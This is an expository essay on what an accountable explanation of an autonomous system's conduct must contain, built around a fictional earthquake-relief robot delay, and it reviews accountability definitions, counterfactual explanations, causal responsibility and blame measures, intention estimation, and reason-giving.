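# Explaining what an autonomous system did in terms of its responsibilities

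## What it means to give an account, and who is responsible for what

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings, for long periods, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, rescue robots and software agents that schedule staff or approve loans. When such a system does something harmful or puzzling, someone usually wants an explanation, such as a supervisor, an injured person or a court. Much of the computer science research on this problem develops methods that show how a system arrived at its output. Scholars of law, philosophy and public administration also want the explanation to let its recipient judge whether everyone with a duty in the matter fulfilled it. An explanation that allows this judgement is an accountable explanation. People disagree about what it has to contain, partly because everyday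 speech blurs the differences between certain words, especially "accountable", "responsible" and "transparent".

A fictional case helps to distinguish them. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a relief operation after an earthquake, to which several countries have sent robots and drones. Some drones map the area and identify safe zones, one large drone makes deliveries, and the ground robots carry supplies, clear debris or rescue casualties. A human operator sets the mission's priorities and rules, overrides the machines in critical situations, and calls them to account when things go wrong, mainly to prevent a repeat.

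Supply robot S1 has to make a delivery in zone X, where rescue robot C3 is collecting casualties. The routes are narrow, and S1 blocks C3. Since rescue ranks above delivery, S1 gives way and takes another route, which should delay it by an hour. On the new route it meets an unmapped obstacle. Debris-clearing robot D8 has to leave its work to help, and several more hours pass. Meanwhile, the condition of the wounded in the zone gets much worse. The operator notices and asks why.

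No machine in this story has obviously broken down, so the operator cannot settle the matter by finding the faulty part.

### The operator as a forum

Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 conceptions of the term. Several writers on AI have therefore borrowed a deliberately narrow definition from public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a minister, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. In the earthquake case, the operator is the forum and S1 is the actor. An account, in this sense,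 is an explanation that an actor gives to someone entitled to ask for it and to judge the conduct it describes.

Under Bovens's definition, a press release does not count as accountability, because it addresses nobody in particular and nobody can question it. Nor does an explanation that the actor was free to withhold. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a forum that hears an explanation and lets the matter drop has still held the actor to account, provided that it could have done otherwise. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone yet often secure redress, and because forums sometimes approve of what they hear and reward it.

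Lindberg, writing in 2013 on political accountability, considered this wording a step backwards because speaking of "an actor and a forum" blurs the line between accountability and other constraints on an actor's power. In his definition, one party delegates some decision-making power to another, keeps the right to demand a justification, and may impose a sanction if none is given. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, reads him as excluding every other kind of sanction from accountability. Suppose S1 explains the delay fully and honestly, and the explanation reveals a bad decision. On Kun's reading of Lindberg, accountability is then complete, and any penalty for the decision itself counts as something else. Under Bovens's definition, the forum can still impose consequences for the conduct. Bovens also points out that many forums, such as courts, never delegated anything to the actors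 they judge. This seems decisive for autonomous systems. A definition that starts from delegation fits the operator and S1 well enough, but it fits a pedestrian and a driverless car badly, because the people autonomous systems injure have often delegated nothing to them.

Scholars word their definitions of accountability differently but agree on much of the substance. In *The Public Accountability Review*, Schillemans (2013) examined 210 papers from six disciplines. About half defined accountability formally, and roughly three quarters of those stayed within what he calls a minimal consensus. Under this consensus, accountability means answering for past conduct to others who have a legitimate claim on the actor's work, through a process with distinct phases. In the information phase, the actor reports what it did. In the debating phase, the forum assesses the report, asks for more information,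 and hears the actor's defense. In the judgment phase, the forum reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose sanctions.

The middle phase is easy to leave out when the actor is a machine. A system that prints a report has completed only the information phase. The operator may want to know why S1 did not take a more direct route and, after learning that C3 prevented it, may want to question C3 as well. Kun observes that work on accountable AI tends to concentrate on the request for information and the reply, and often leaves out discussion. If the debating phase is part of accountability, an explanation cannot be a finished document that the system's makers design once for every audience, because it has to hold up under questions they did not foresee.

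Judgement also needs a standard that somebody has set beforehand. *Accountability for Children's Rights*, a working paper for UNICEF (Gibbons, 2015), lists setting the standard as a separate element, before gathering information, judging and sanctioning. In Cranefield and Oren's example, a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25 has nothing to answer for, although a faster trip was possible. Likewise, S1 is late only compared with a delivery time that the operator could reasonably expect. A complete record of its movements would not contain that expectation unless somebody had added it.

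Cranefield and Oren summarise four remedies that Gibbons says may follow a judgement. Redress, the most common, corrects the failure or achieves the intended result by other means; in the earthquake case, the operator sends the large drone with the supplies. Compensation pays for the harm, and a sanction punishes the responsible party. A guarantee of non-repetition changes rules, training or monitoring so that the failure does not recur. Each remedy requires different information from the explanation. The operator can order redress while knowing almost nothing about why S1 was late. To sanction anyone, the operator has to know who failed in which duty, and to prevent a repetition, the operator has to know what would have prevented the failure, which may have nothing to do with fault. Cranefield and Oren mention a contractor who followed every current safety regulation. A tribunal may find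 that the contractor has no case to answer and still recommend further precautions.

The operator may also have to give an account. Some days later in the scenario, several mapping drones stop working because the operator had postponed their maintenance without consulting a technician, and the operator's supervisor now asks the questions. Bovens describes similar chains in government, where a minister is the forum for civil servants and an actor before parliament. An account of the late delivery may therefore have to serve more than one listener, and it may also concern the person who first demanded it.

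### Four ways to be responsible for a late delivery

If the operator asks who was responsible, the answer depends on what the operator means by "responsible." Cranefield and Oren mention two philosophers who each listed nine senses of the word. Four senses matter most in disputes about autonomous systems.

Task responsibility is a duty, assigned before the event, to bring something about or prevent it. S1's task was to deliver supplies to zone X, C3's was to rescue casualties there, the mapping drones' was to chart the area, and the operator's was to set priorities. They had these tasks before anything went wrong, and would still have had them if the delivery had arrived early.

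Causal responsibility is backward-looking and means having contributed to an outcome. It is easy to acquire. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from Dubnick, a scholar of public administration, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage but does not have to account for it to anybody.

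The earthquake case shows how the two kinds of responsibility differ. C3 contributed to the delay, since S1 would not have changed its route without it, but C3 was doing what it had to do. The mapping drones were responsible for charting hazards, and the missing entry on their map helped send S1 into the obstacle, but we can't tell whether they failed without knowing how complete and current their map had to be. S1 carries both kinds of responsibility, because its task went unfulfilled for hours and its choice of route was among the causes. Yet S1 complied throughout with its norms (rules about what an agent must, may or must not do under given conditions), including one on when to request a new map. An agent can therefore leave a task unfulfilled without breaking a norm.

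Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most analyses share at least three conditions. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences; and must have been free to act otherwise. S1 meets the causal condition. It has a commonly accepted excuse on the knowledge condition, because no map showed the obstacle. Whether it meets the freedom condition is contentious, since many philosophers hold that no robot has the relevant kind of freedom and that only humans can bear blame. The same conditions apply to the operator, who chose the priorities and approved the rules, and who could perhaps have foreseen that a map becomes outdated quickly after an earthquake. The wounded may well have suffered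 avoidable harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Legal responsibility depends on what the law says, and the law can assign it to someone who is not responsible in the other senses. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type, because statutes and precedents spell out the standard in detail, but the results can still be surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an Italian case about a YouTube video in which four students assaulted a disabled person. Google removed the video when the police asked, two months after the students had uploaded it. A judge nonetheless convicted three Google executives under data protection law, holding that the company had processed the video without adequate privacy precautions and had not properly told the uploaders about their own duties. Critics replied that a platform cannot answer for everything its users do, while defenders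 of the verdict thought a company should not profit from uploads and escape liability for the damage. An appeal court later acquitted the executives. The two sides disagreed over Google's legal duties, though neither claimed that it had taken part in the assault. Similarly, if the law made the owner of a relief robot pay for the consequences of late deliveries, the owner of S1 would owe the wounded money even if S1, the operator and the owner had all done nothing wrong.

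All four kinds of responsibility become harder to assign as more parties take part. Researchers call this the problem of many hands. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and half-hearted follow-up of accident reports all played a part. The investigators Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any one person.

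Bovens describes four ways forums have found around this problem. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its highest official, any member regardless of what that member did, or each individual in proportion to their actual contribution. He considers the individual strategy the most morally defensible when sanctions are being considered. It also requires the most detailed explanation. A forum has little need to know what passed between S1 and C3 if it is content to hold the relief mission liable as a body. But to divide the blame fairly among the makers of S1, the mapping team and the operator, it needs to know what each had undertaken to do, what each knew, and when.

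### Disclosure without an answer

A natural way to answer the operator's question is to hand over all of S1's code, sensor logs, maps and planning data. This is technical transparency, the disclosure of how a system works. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) sorts the terms that policy documents use for such demands. It takes transparency to mean that relevant information about a system is readily available from the start, without anyone having to ask. Intelligibility, or interpretability, also requires that people can understand the information. Explainability builds on both and overlaps with them, so some documents use it as a synonym for interpretability. Its most useful sense here is a system's capacity to produce an understandable explanation of what it did in a particular case.

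A system can have all of these properties without anyone being obliged to answer to anyone else. Answerability adds that obligation, so an answerable party can be called on to give reasons, whether or not blame or sanction follows. Williams and colleagues find answerability at the core of every account of accountability they examine. They argue that the other concepts have little force without it, because a duty to be transparent achieves nothing if no one can call an organisation to account for breaching it. Accountability in Bovens's sense adds the forum's power to judge and the possibility of consequences.

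In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox tests the popular belief that openness leads to accountability by itself. The belief relies on the power of shame, but the shameless may not mind exposure. After reviewing the empirical literature, Fox concludes that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. The result depends on an institution's capacities. If it can only disseminate existing information, the result is what he calls opaque transparency. If outsiders can also demand explanations, new information about conduct comes to light, and transparency becomes clear. Fox counts this as a soft form of accountability. The hard form also requires a capacity to sanction or compensate. In his essay *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, Fox examines reforms based on the maxim that sunlight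 is the best disinfectant and looks for the missing links between disclosure and accountability.

The relief mission can illustrate both halves of his conclusion. The team behind S1 might publish logs that no one with authority opens. Conversely, S1 might answer every question from the operator in a closed session that has real consequences, while the wounded and the public never learn why the supplies came late.

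Fox and Bovens disagree about soft accountability, since Bovens requires that consequences at least be possible. Kun goes further and holds that there is no accountability without sanction. This disagreement matters less for the content of an explanation than one might expect, because an operator who cannot punish anybody still has to be able to judge, and logs do not record what S1 owed to whom. Cranefield and Oren add that a human recipient is very unlikely to have the time or the skill to analyse a complete record, so a person or a program has to select from it. Making that selection requires a view of what the operator needs to know.

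*An Interactionist View of Accountability* (Papadopoulos, 2023) quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says that accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, formulating and applying standards for both conduct and the reasons given for it, and having the capacity to sanction. Hardly anyone denies that all of this has to happen somewhere, but people disagree about how much of it the explanation itself must supply. In our example, the supplies were hours late, the wounded are worse, and the operator is waiting for an answer. On one view, the answer need only identify what caused the delay, and the forum can do the rest. On another, it must give the reasons on which S1 acted, and on a third, it must state what duties S1 and the others had and whether they met them. Others think the operator has asked the wrong party, because only people can give an account.

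## The view that a causal explanation is enough

A causal explanation identifies the factors that produced a system's behaviour and the changes that would have led to different behaviour. People who think this is enough for accountability point out that the forum already has standards. A regulator knows which grounds for refusing a loan are illegal, and the relief operator knows that rescue ranks above delivery, but they don't know what happened. An explanation limited to causes also leaves the verdict to the forum, whereas a system that reported on its own compliance would be helping to judge itself. Since different forums apply different standards to the same event, one factual explanation can serve them all.

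Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reached a position close to this one by examining when American law makes people explain their decisions. They found that the law varies greatly in when it requires an explanation but is fairly consistent in what the explanation must contain. The recipient usually needs to learn whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. They therefore propose that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, and should answer at least one of three questions.

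One question about a decision is what its main factors were. A judge in a custody case must consider the child's interests, and a prosecutor must not consider race, so a list of factors, ideally in order of weight, helps show whether they complied. Another question is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. This is useful when information has both proper and improper uses, as race once had in American college admissions. The last is why two similar cases came out differently, or why two different cases came out the same. A bank may refuse a loan because of low income, but it should not give income more weight for one applicant than for another in much the same position.

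In all these examples, the rule comes from outside the explanation, and the explanation supplies the fact that the forum applies the rule to. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think AI systems can usually provide such facts, though doing so is sometimes a considerable burden, and recommend holding the systems to a standard similar to the human one for now.

They also describe when it is reasonable to demand an explanation. The decision must have affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was a mistake must be useful, and there must be some reason to suspect that it was. A casino cannot ask a lucky gambler to explain a bet, because it has no claim against the gambler and nothing to learn. If a driverless car suddenly leaves an empty road, that alone is reason to suspect a mistake. The late delivery in the earthquake case meets all three conditions, since the wounded suffered,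 the operator can still act, and a delay of several hours suggests that something went wrong.

The view fits strict liability especially well, because a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing that the maker was careless. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that the maker's explanation of its design decision is then irrelevant. The court needs to know whether the defendant caused the injury, not why it chose the design.

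### The smallest change that alters a decision

A counterfactual explanation is one way to answer the question about changing a factor. It describes how the facts would have had to differ for the system to produce another result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant it refused a loan because the applicant earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. The applicant learns something about the decision, may find grounds to contest it, and knows what to change before applying again. The bank can give this explanation without describing how its model works inside.

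A program can find such explanations by searching for the nearest case in which the model's output is different. Let x be the applicant's actual data, f the trained model and y′ the desired output. The program keeps the model fixed and looks for altered data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the output for the altered data moves away from the desired output. The second is the distance between the altered data and the real data. In practice the program increases λ step by step, which gives the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to the desired one.

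The result depends heavily on how the programmer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies across the data. Suppose that incomes typically vary by £10,000 and time at the current address by two years. Raising income by £15,000 then costs 1.5, as does adding three years at the address. Adding up absolute differences in this way also tends to produce solutions that change a few features and leave the rest alone, and people find those easier to understand.

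Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 adjustable weights, far too many for a student to make sense of. It predicted a below-average grade for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, so the researchers searched for the nearest case with an average prediction. When their distance measure ignored the different scales of the features, the nearest case was a white student with an exam score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, which is well outside the normal range. After they corrected for scale, it was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

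Both answers changed the student's race, so the method revealed a bias without anybody inspecting the weights. But the two answers give the student very different ideas of what else stood in the way, only because the programmer chose a different distance measure for each. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual may leave race unchanged even when race mattered, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the facts. Proving that race influenced a decision also does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since there may be circumstances that justify using race, which a court would have to look for elsewhere.

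Interpretability research, in a narrower sense than policy documents use, examines the computation inside a neural network, which counterfactual explanations do not. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then suppress or strengthen them to see whether the output changes. By 2025 they could trace some of the intermediate steps behind individual answers from large language models, although much of the computation remained unexplained. For a forum, this is a refined form of technical transparency. It might one day establish that a driving network had detected a pedestrian before it failed to brake, which a court would want to know. But the duty to brake comes from traffic law, so it cannot be discovered by studying the network.

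### Dividing responsibility among several causes

Unlike a loan refusal, which has one decision-maker, the late delivery had several contributors, and a forum may want to know how much each one mattered. The simplest causal test is whether the outcome would have happened without a given factor, but this test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, removing any one vote would not have changed the result, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

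*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, starts from a more permissive definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. A factor is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some other facts had changed, subject to conditions that exclude spurious causes. Lawyers have a comparable idea in the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Each of the eleven votes passes this test because it is necessary within a set of six. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) compares the NESS test with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

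A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before the outcome depends on that factor. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before a given voter's switch would reverse it, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, any one of the winner's voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. Those who voted for the loser did not cause the victory and have a degree of 0.

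Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. However, the measure does not divide responsibility into shares. The six voters in the close election each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6, so a court could not use these numbers directly to split damages. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out a related weakness. Suppose players 1 and 3 together could have prevented an outcome, and so could players 2 and 3, but players 1 and 2 could not, and no player could have done so alone. All three get a degree of 1/2, although player 3 was indispensable. The paper proposes using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Here it gives player 3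 two thirds of the responsibility and the others one sixth each.

The result also depends on how much detail the model of the event includes. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. In a coarse model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the outcome would depend on her only if Billy didn't throw. In a finer model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, her degree is 1. If the modeller then rules out situations in which Billy throws and misses, because he never misses, her degree returns to 1/2.

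All of this assumes complete knowledge of the facts. To assess blame, Chockler and Halpern also consider what the agent knew before acting. They list the situations the agent thought possible, calculate the degree of responsibility in each, and average the results according to how likely the agent thought each one was:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

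Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and each knows that exactly one rifle contains a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thought there was a one in ten chance that the live bullet was his, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The calculation is harder to keep neutral when the agent may be at fault for not knowing something. A doctor gives a patient a drug that kills people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know this, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer may reply that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known of it and measured the patient's blood pressure, in which case the degree is high. The formula works with either state of knowledge, and Chockler and Halpern leave lawyers to argue over which to use, but "should have known" describes a duty. They also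 say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement.

### Estimating intention from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to add intention without looking inside the system. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops a method that he and several colleagues first published in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). The method compares what an agent did with what it could have done. The analyst needs a model of the environment that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to a given next situation. This model represents the agent as a policy, a rule that selects an action in every situation.

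For any outcome, such as a collision, a computer can then calculate three probabilities. P_max is the chance of a collision under the policy most likely to cause one, P_min is the chance under the policy least likely to, and P_agent is the chance under the agent's own policy. From these, Cano Córdoba defines

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The intention quotient shows where the agent's policy lies between the one that best avoids the outcome and the one that best achieves it. Suppose a driver determined to hit a pedestrian would succeed with probability 0.9, the most careful driver would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.1, and the car being investigated has a probability of 0.7. Its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A moment later the car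 is on ice, where the probabilities range only from 0.50 to 0.55, and its own is 0.50. The quotient is now 0, but this is very weak evidence about the car because its agency is only 0.05. The method therefore weights each quotient by its agency. The average over the two moments is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.85, or about 0.71, whereas a plain average would be 0.375.

Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocks the view, and a puddle makes the road slippery. He had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. He counted behaviour as intentional only if the intention quotient was at least 0.75 and the average agency at least 0.5, and he treated a quotient of 0.25 or less with the same agency as evidence against intention. The accident gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, because even a careful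 driver could have done little on that road. So the program generated variations on the accident, with a drier road, a clear view or a more cautious pedestrian, and calculated what the same car would have done in them. He then repeated the analysis with two other drivers.

| Driver, as programmed | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
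| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The method identified the first and third drivers correctly. It reached its limit of 100 scenarios without a verdict on the second, which seems reasonable for a driver that was reckless rather than malicious. This illustrates the method more than it validates it, since Cano Córdoba built the drivers himself, chose reasonable but arbitrary thresholds, and did not check whether people would judge the drivers the same way. A real investigation would also need an accurate model of the environment, which often does not exist.

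A more basic limit is that behaviour does not reveal what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera reads speed limit signs of 30 as 80. The method would find evidence of intentional speeding in slow zones, even though the car was trying to obey the limit. He replies, correctly, that other road users face the same danger either way. But such a mistake is a familiar excuse, and it also gives the forum a reason to look at whoever tested the camera.

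The calculation also includes a judgement about good driving. A car could avoid nearly every collision by never moving, so P_min would mean little if the analyst allowed every policy. Cano Córdoba therefore excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The exclusion is sensible, but it requires the analyst to adopt a view of how cars ought to drive before calculating anything.

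### A causal explanation of the late delivery

These tools allow a fairly complete causal explanation of S1's delay. Giving way to C3 caused the first hour of it, and the unmapped obstacle caused the rest. Cranefield and Oren also explain why S1 had not asked for a special mapping flight. Its rules allowed such a request only if the mission had a priority above 5 and the latest map was at least a day old. The mission met the first condition, but the map was only two hours old.

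Several counterfactuals follow from the causal explanation. If C3 had been elsewhere, S1 would have taken the direct route. If there had been no obstacle, S1 would have been about an hour late. And if the rule had allowed requests once a map was an hour old, S1 could have asked for a flight, which would presumably have found the obstacle. In Cranefield and Oren's story, the operator makes this change to the rule for all the robots, so the causal explanation was enough for preventing a repetition.

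This view runs into difficulty when the operator wants to judge conduct. On these assumptions, changing any one of C3's rescue, the obstacle or the age limit in the rule would have prevented the delay of several hours, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The same may be true of the operator's failure to send the large delivery drone at the start. Yet the operator will treat these factors very differently. C3 was doing its job, and nobody put the obstacle there. Somebody chose the age limit, and it may have been a poor choice. The failure to send the drone matters to the judgment only if somebody should have sent it.

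The difficulty remains even with degrees of blame. Suppose S1, relying on a two-hour-old map, estimated a 5 per cent chance that the new route was blocked. Its degree of blame for choosing that route is then 0.05. But if S1 should have allowed for how quickly ground changes after an earthquake, and the right estimate was 40 per cent, its degree of blame is 0.4. The sensor logs may help establish the true risk, but they cannot show how much S1 was required to know about it.

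### Whether causal models can include duties

The main objection to the causal view is that a causal explanation leaves out what anybody ought to have done. Defenders of the view reply that the forum already knows this. They are right about general standards, since a court knows the law of negligence and the relief operator knows the order of priorities. But many duties are particular to the case. A court hearing a claim from the wounded would not know how often the mapping team had promised to update its maps, or who had to check that it did.

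A causal history may not contain these duties either. Suppose the mapping team had promised to survey the route every hour and then forgot. The promise didn't change what anyone did, so it was not among the causes of the delay. The team's failure to survey the route was a cause, but so was the failure of anyone else who could have surveyed it and found the obstacle. Only the promise distinguishes the team's failure from the others. A complete list of causes could therefore leave out the promise, which is what makes the team answerable.

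People mix norms into ordinary causal language, which partly hides this problem. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2019) describes an experiment about a plant lover who tells two hired gardeners which fertiliser to use. One gardener uses the wrong kind, and plants die. When researchers asked about the causal effect of the fertiliser, participants mostly attributed the deaths to the gardener who had broken the instruction. They chose that gardener more often if the story described the act as intentional, and less often if it described the act as an accident. Psychologists disagree about why. People may hear a question about causes as a question about accountability, or norms may affect which causes they consider. Either way, when someone tells a forum that something was "the cause" of an accident, they may be presenting a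 judgement as a fact.

One reply is to include such norms explicitly in the causal model. Under the refined definition of causation that Halpern reviews, a factor is, roughly, a better candidate for a cause if removing it would make the situation more normal. In the earthquake case, a rescue robot collecting casualties is normal and a blocked route is not, so the blocked route is a better candidate than C3's rescue, which is closer to how the operator would see it. But "normal" can mean either usual or required. If the mapping team forgot its survey every day, forgetting would be usual but still a breach of duty. To get the right answer, the modeller has to choose the second sense and find out from some other source what the team's duties were.

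Kacianka and colleagues go further and try to represent accountability itself in causal models. Their structural causal models have three parts: background variables that the model does not explain, variables that it does explain, and functions that determine each explained variable from the others. Arrows show which variables depend on which. Because definitions of accountability vary so much, Kacianka and colleagues propose expressing each one as a pattern of variables and arrows. Engineers could keep a catalogue of these patterns, choose one that suits their system, and use it to decide what data the system has to log.

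A causal model has the advantage of being unambiguous, as *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) argues, so people can see what a definition of accountability implies and criticise it. The model's structure can also show that an agent's actions could not have contributed to an outcome, in which case that agent cannot be accountable for it. This reasoning is persuasive for personal blame, but the law sometimes makes an owner or an official answer for what others did.

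But the patterns do not produce the norms they contain. *Designing Accountable Systems* acknowledges that there is no automatic way to translate a definition of accountability into a causal model, and that a model expresses its maker's understanding. Kacianka and colleagues likewise warn that modelling is highly subjective. In one of their examples, the Roman commander Titus Manlius ordered his troops not to leave their posts. His son, out on patrol, accepted an enemy's challenge to a duel and won, and his father had him executed. In the model, insults lead to the son's reaction, the reaction to the duel, and the duel to a breach of discipline. Unlike the other arrows, the last one depends on the father's order, and someone who knew everything about the fight but nothing about the order would have had no reason to draw it.

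Their second example is the fatal 2018 collision between an autonomous Uber test car and a pedestrian, where it is less clear whose norm belongs in the model. The forum, which they call the principal, could be the company, the safety driver, a regulator or several of these at once. A regulator might care about road safety and the company about avoiding a public relations disaster, so the same logs would be measured against different norms. Kacianka and colleagues conclude that a forum must know that it has this role before it can exercise oversight, and that the decision about what to log also depends on this.

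## The view that the system must give its reasons

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that an explanation of what an autonomous system did should state what the system took to be true and what it was trying to achieve, as a person's explanation of her own actions would. Suppose a hospital panel asks a surgeon why she operated without waiting for a scan. She might answer that she believed the patient was bleeding internally and that she was trying to save his life. The panel can then ask whether she had grounds for the belief and whether the aim was worth the risk. Even a complete description of the activity in her brain would not answer the panel's original question.

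An explanation that gives the system's reasons would supply something that causal methods miss. Cano Córdoba's measure of intention does not distinguish the car in his example, whose camera misreads the speed limit, from a car that is meant to speed. Their reasons differ, since the first has a false belief about the limit and the second has the goal of exceeding it. In the second case, a forum would want to question whoever set the goal.

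Philosophers of responsibility also treat reasons as central. Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts the obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons as one of three dimensions of responsibility, alongside authorship of an action and a duty of care. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts the demand for reasons before blame, which follows only if the answer fails.

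### Reasons that motivate and reasons that justify

The word "reason" has several meanings. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. The betrayal is John's motivating reason, the consideration he acted on. John's knowledge of the betrayal is an explanatory reason, which helps explain the punch but is not the consideration he acted on. A normative reason is a fact that really counts in favour of an act, and many people would deny that a betrayal counts in favour of a punch.

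In the earthquake case, one of S1's motivating reasons for taking the new route was that the route was clear. The route was actually blocked, so this was not a normative reason. The explanatory reason was that S1's map showed no obstacle. S1 also gave way because C3 was rescuing casualties, which was true and counted in favour of giving way. The operator might therefore decide that S1 was justified in leaving the direct route but had only an excuse for choosing the blocked one.

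### From a responsibility gap to a need for reasons

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith (2022) begin their argument for reason-giving explanations with the problem of blame. They imagine a hiring system that ranks an applicant called April last because she is a Black woman. If the company leaves the decision to the system, no person has excluded April and there may be nobody to blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

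Baum and colleagues want to close the gap partly because people who risk blame have an incentive to be careful. They also think April should be able to demand an apology from somebody. Otherwise she is in the same position as someone harmed by a natural disaster, even though people built and used the system that harmed her.

The developers and the managers who bought the system may have done nothing wrong, though they are obvious candidates for blame. Developers often lack the data to test for bias, and even the best possible system will make some bad recommendations in unusual cases. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should often make the final decision, with the system only giving advice. In their example this person, the "human in the loop", is a personnel manager called Herbert.

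Herbert must also meet the knowledge condition for moral responsibility, so his presence alone is not enough. If he follows a system that a trustworthy body has accredited, he knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation that mentioned her race, or a university and a postcode closely associated with it, would at least make him suspicious.

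Herbert needs this knowledge most when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he places April among the best three applicants and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. The system is of little use if its advice helps only when he already agrees with it.

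Baum and colleagues then argue that Herbert should receive the system's motivating reasons. He needs to know which considerations counted for April and which against, how much weight each had, and whether any cancelled another. Suppose April went to Yale after her mother bribed the university. The bribe might cancel the credit for a Yale degree, or it might count against April in its own right as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert might accept one of these uses of the bribe and reject the other. A counterfactual explanation, of the kind Wachter and colleagues propose, would show only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, so Herbert could not tell which use the system had made of it.

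The argument's starting point is questionable. Baum and colleagues concede that April might get some justice if someone who does not deserve blame has to answer for the decision. A forum could also hold the company accountable in Bovens's sense and make it compensate her. And even if April would benefit from having someone to blame, this does not show that Herbert deserves blame.

The argument is limited more severely because it relies on a human in the loop. Baum and colleagues accept that relying on a human may be unsuitable when there is no time to hand over a decision, as with a driverless car in an emergency. But a driverless car is a standard example of a system that has to be explained afterwards. The operator was also not choosing S1's route when S1 turned off the direct one. The argument shows why people need reasons before they decide with a system's help, so the case for giving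 reasons to a forum after a system has acted alone has to rest on the comparison with people such as the surgeon.

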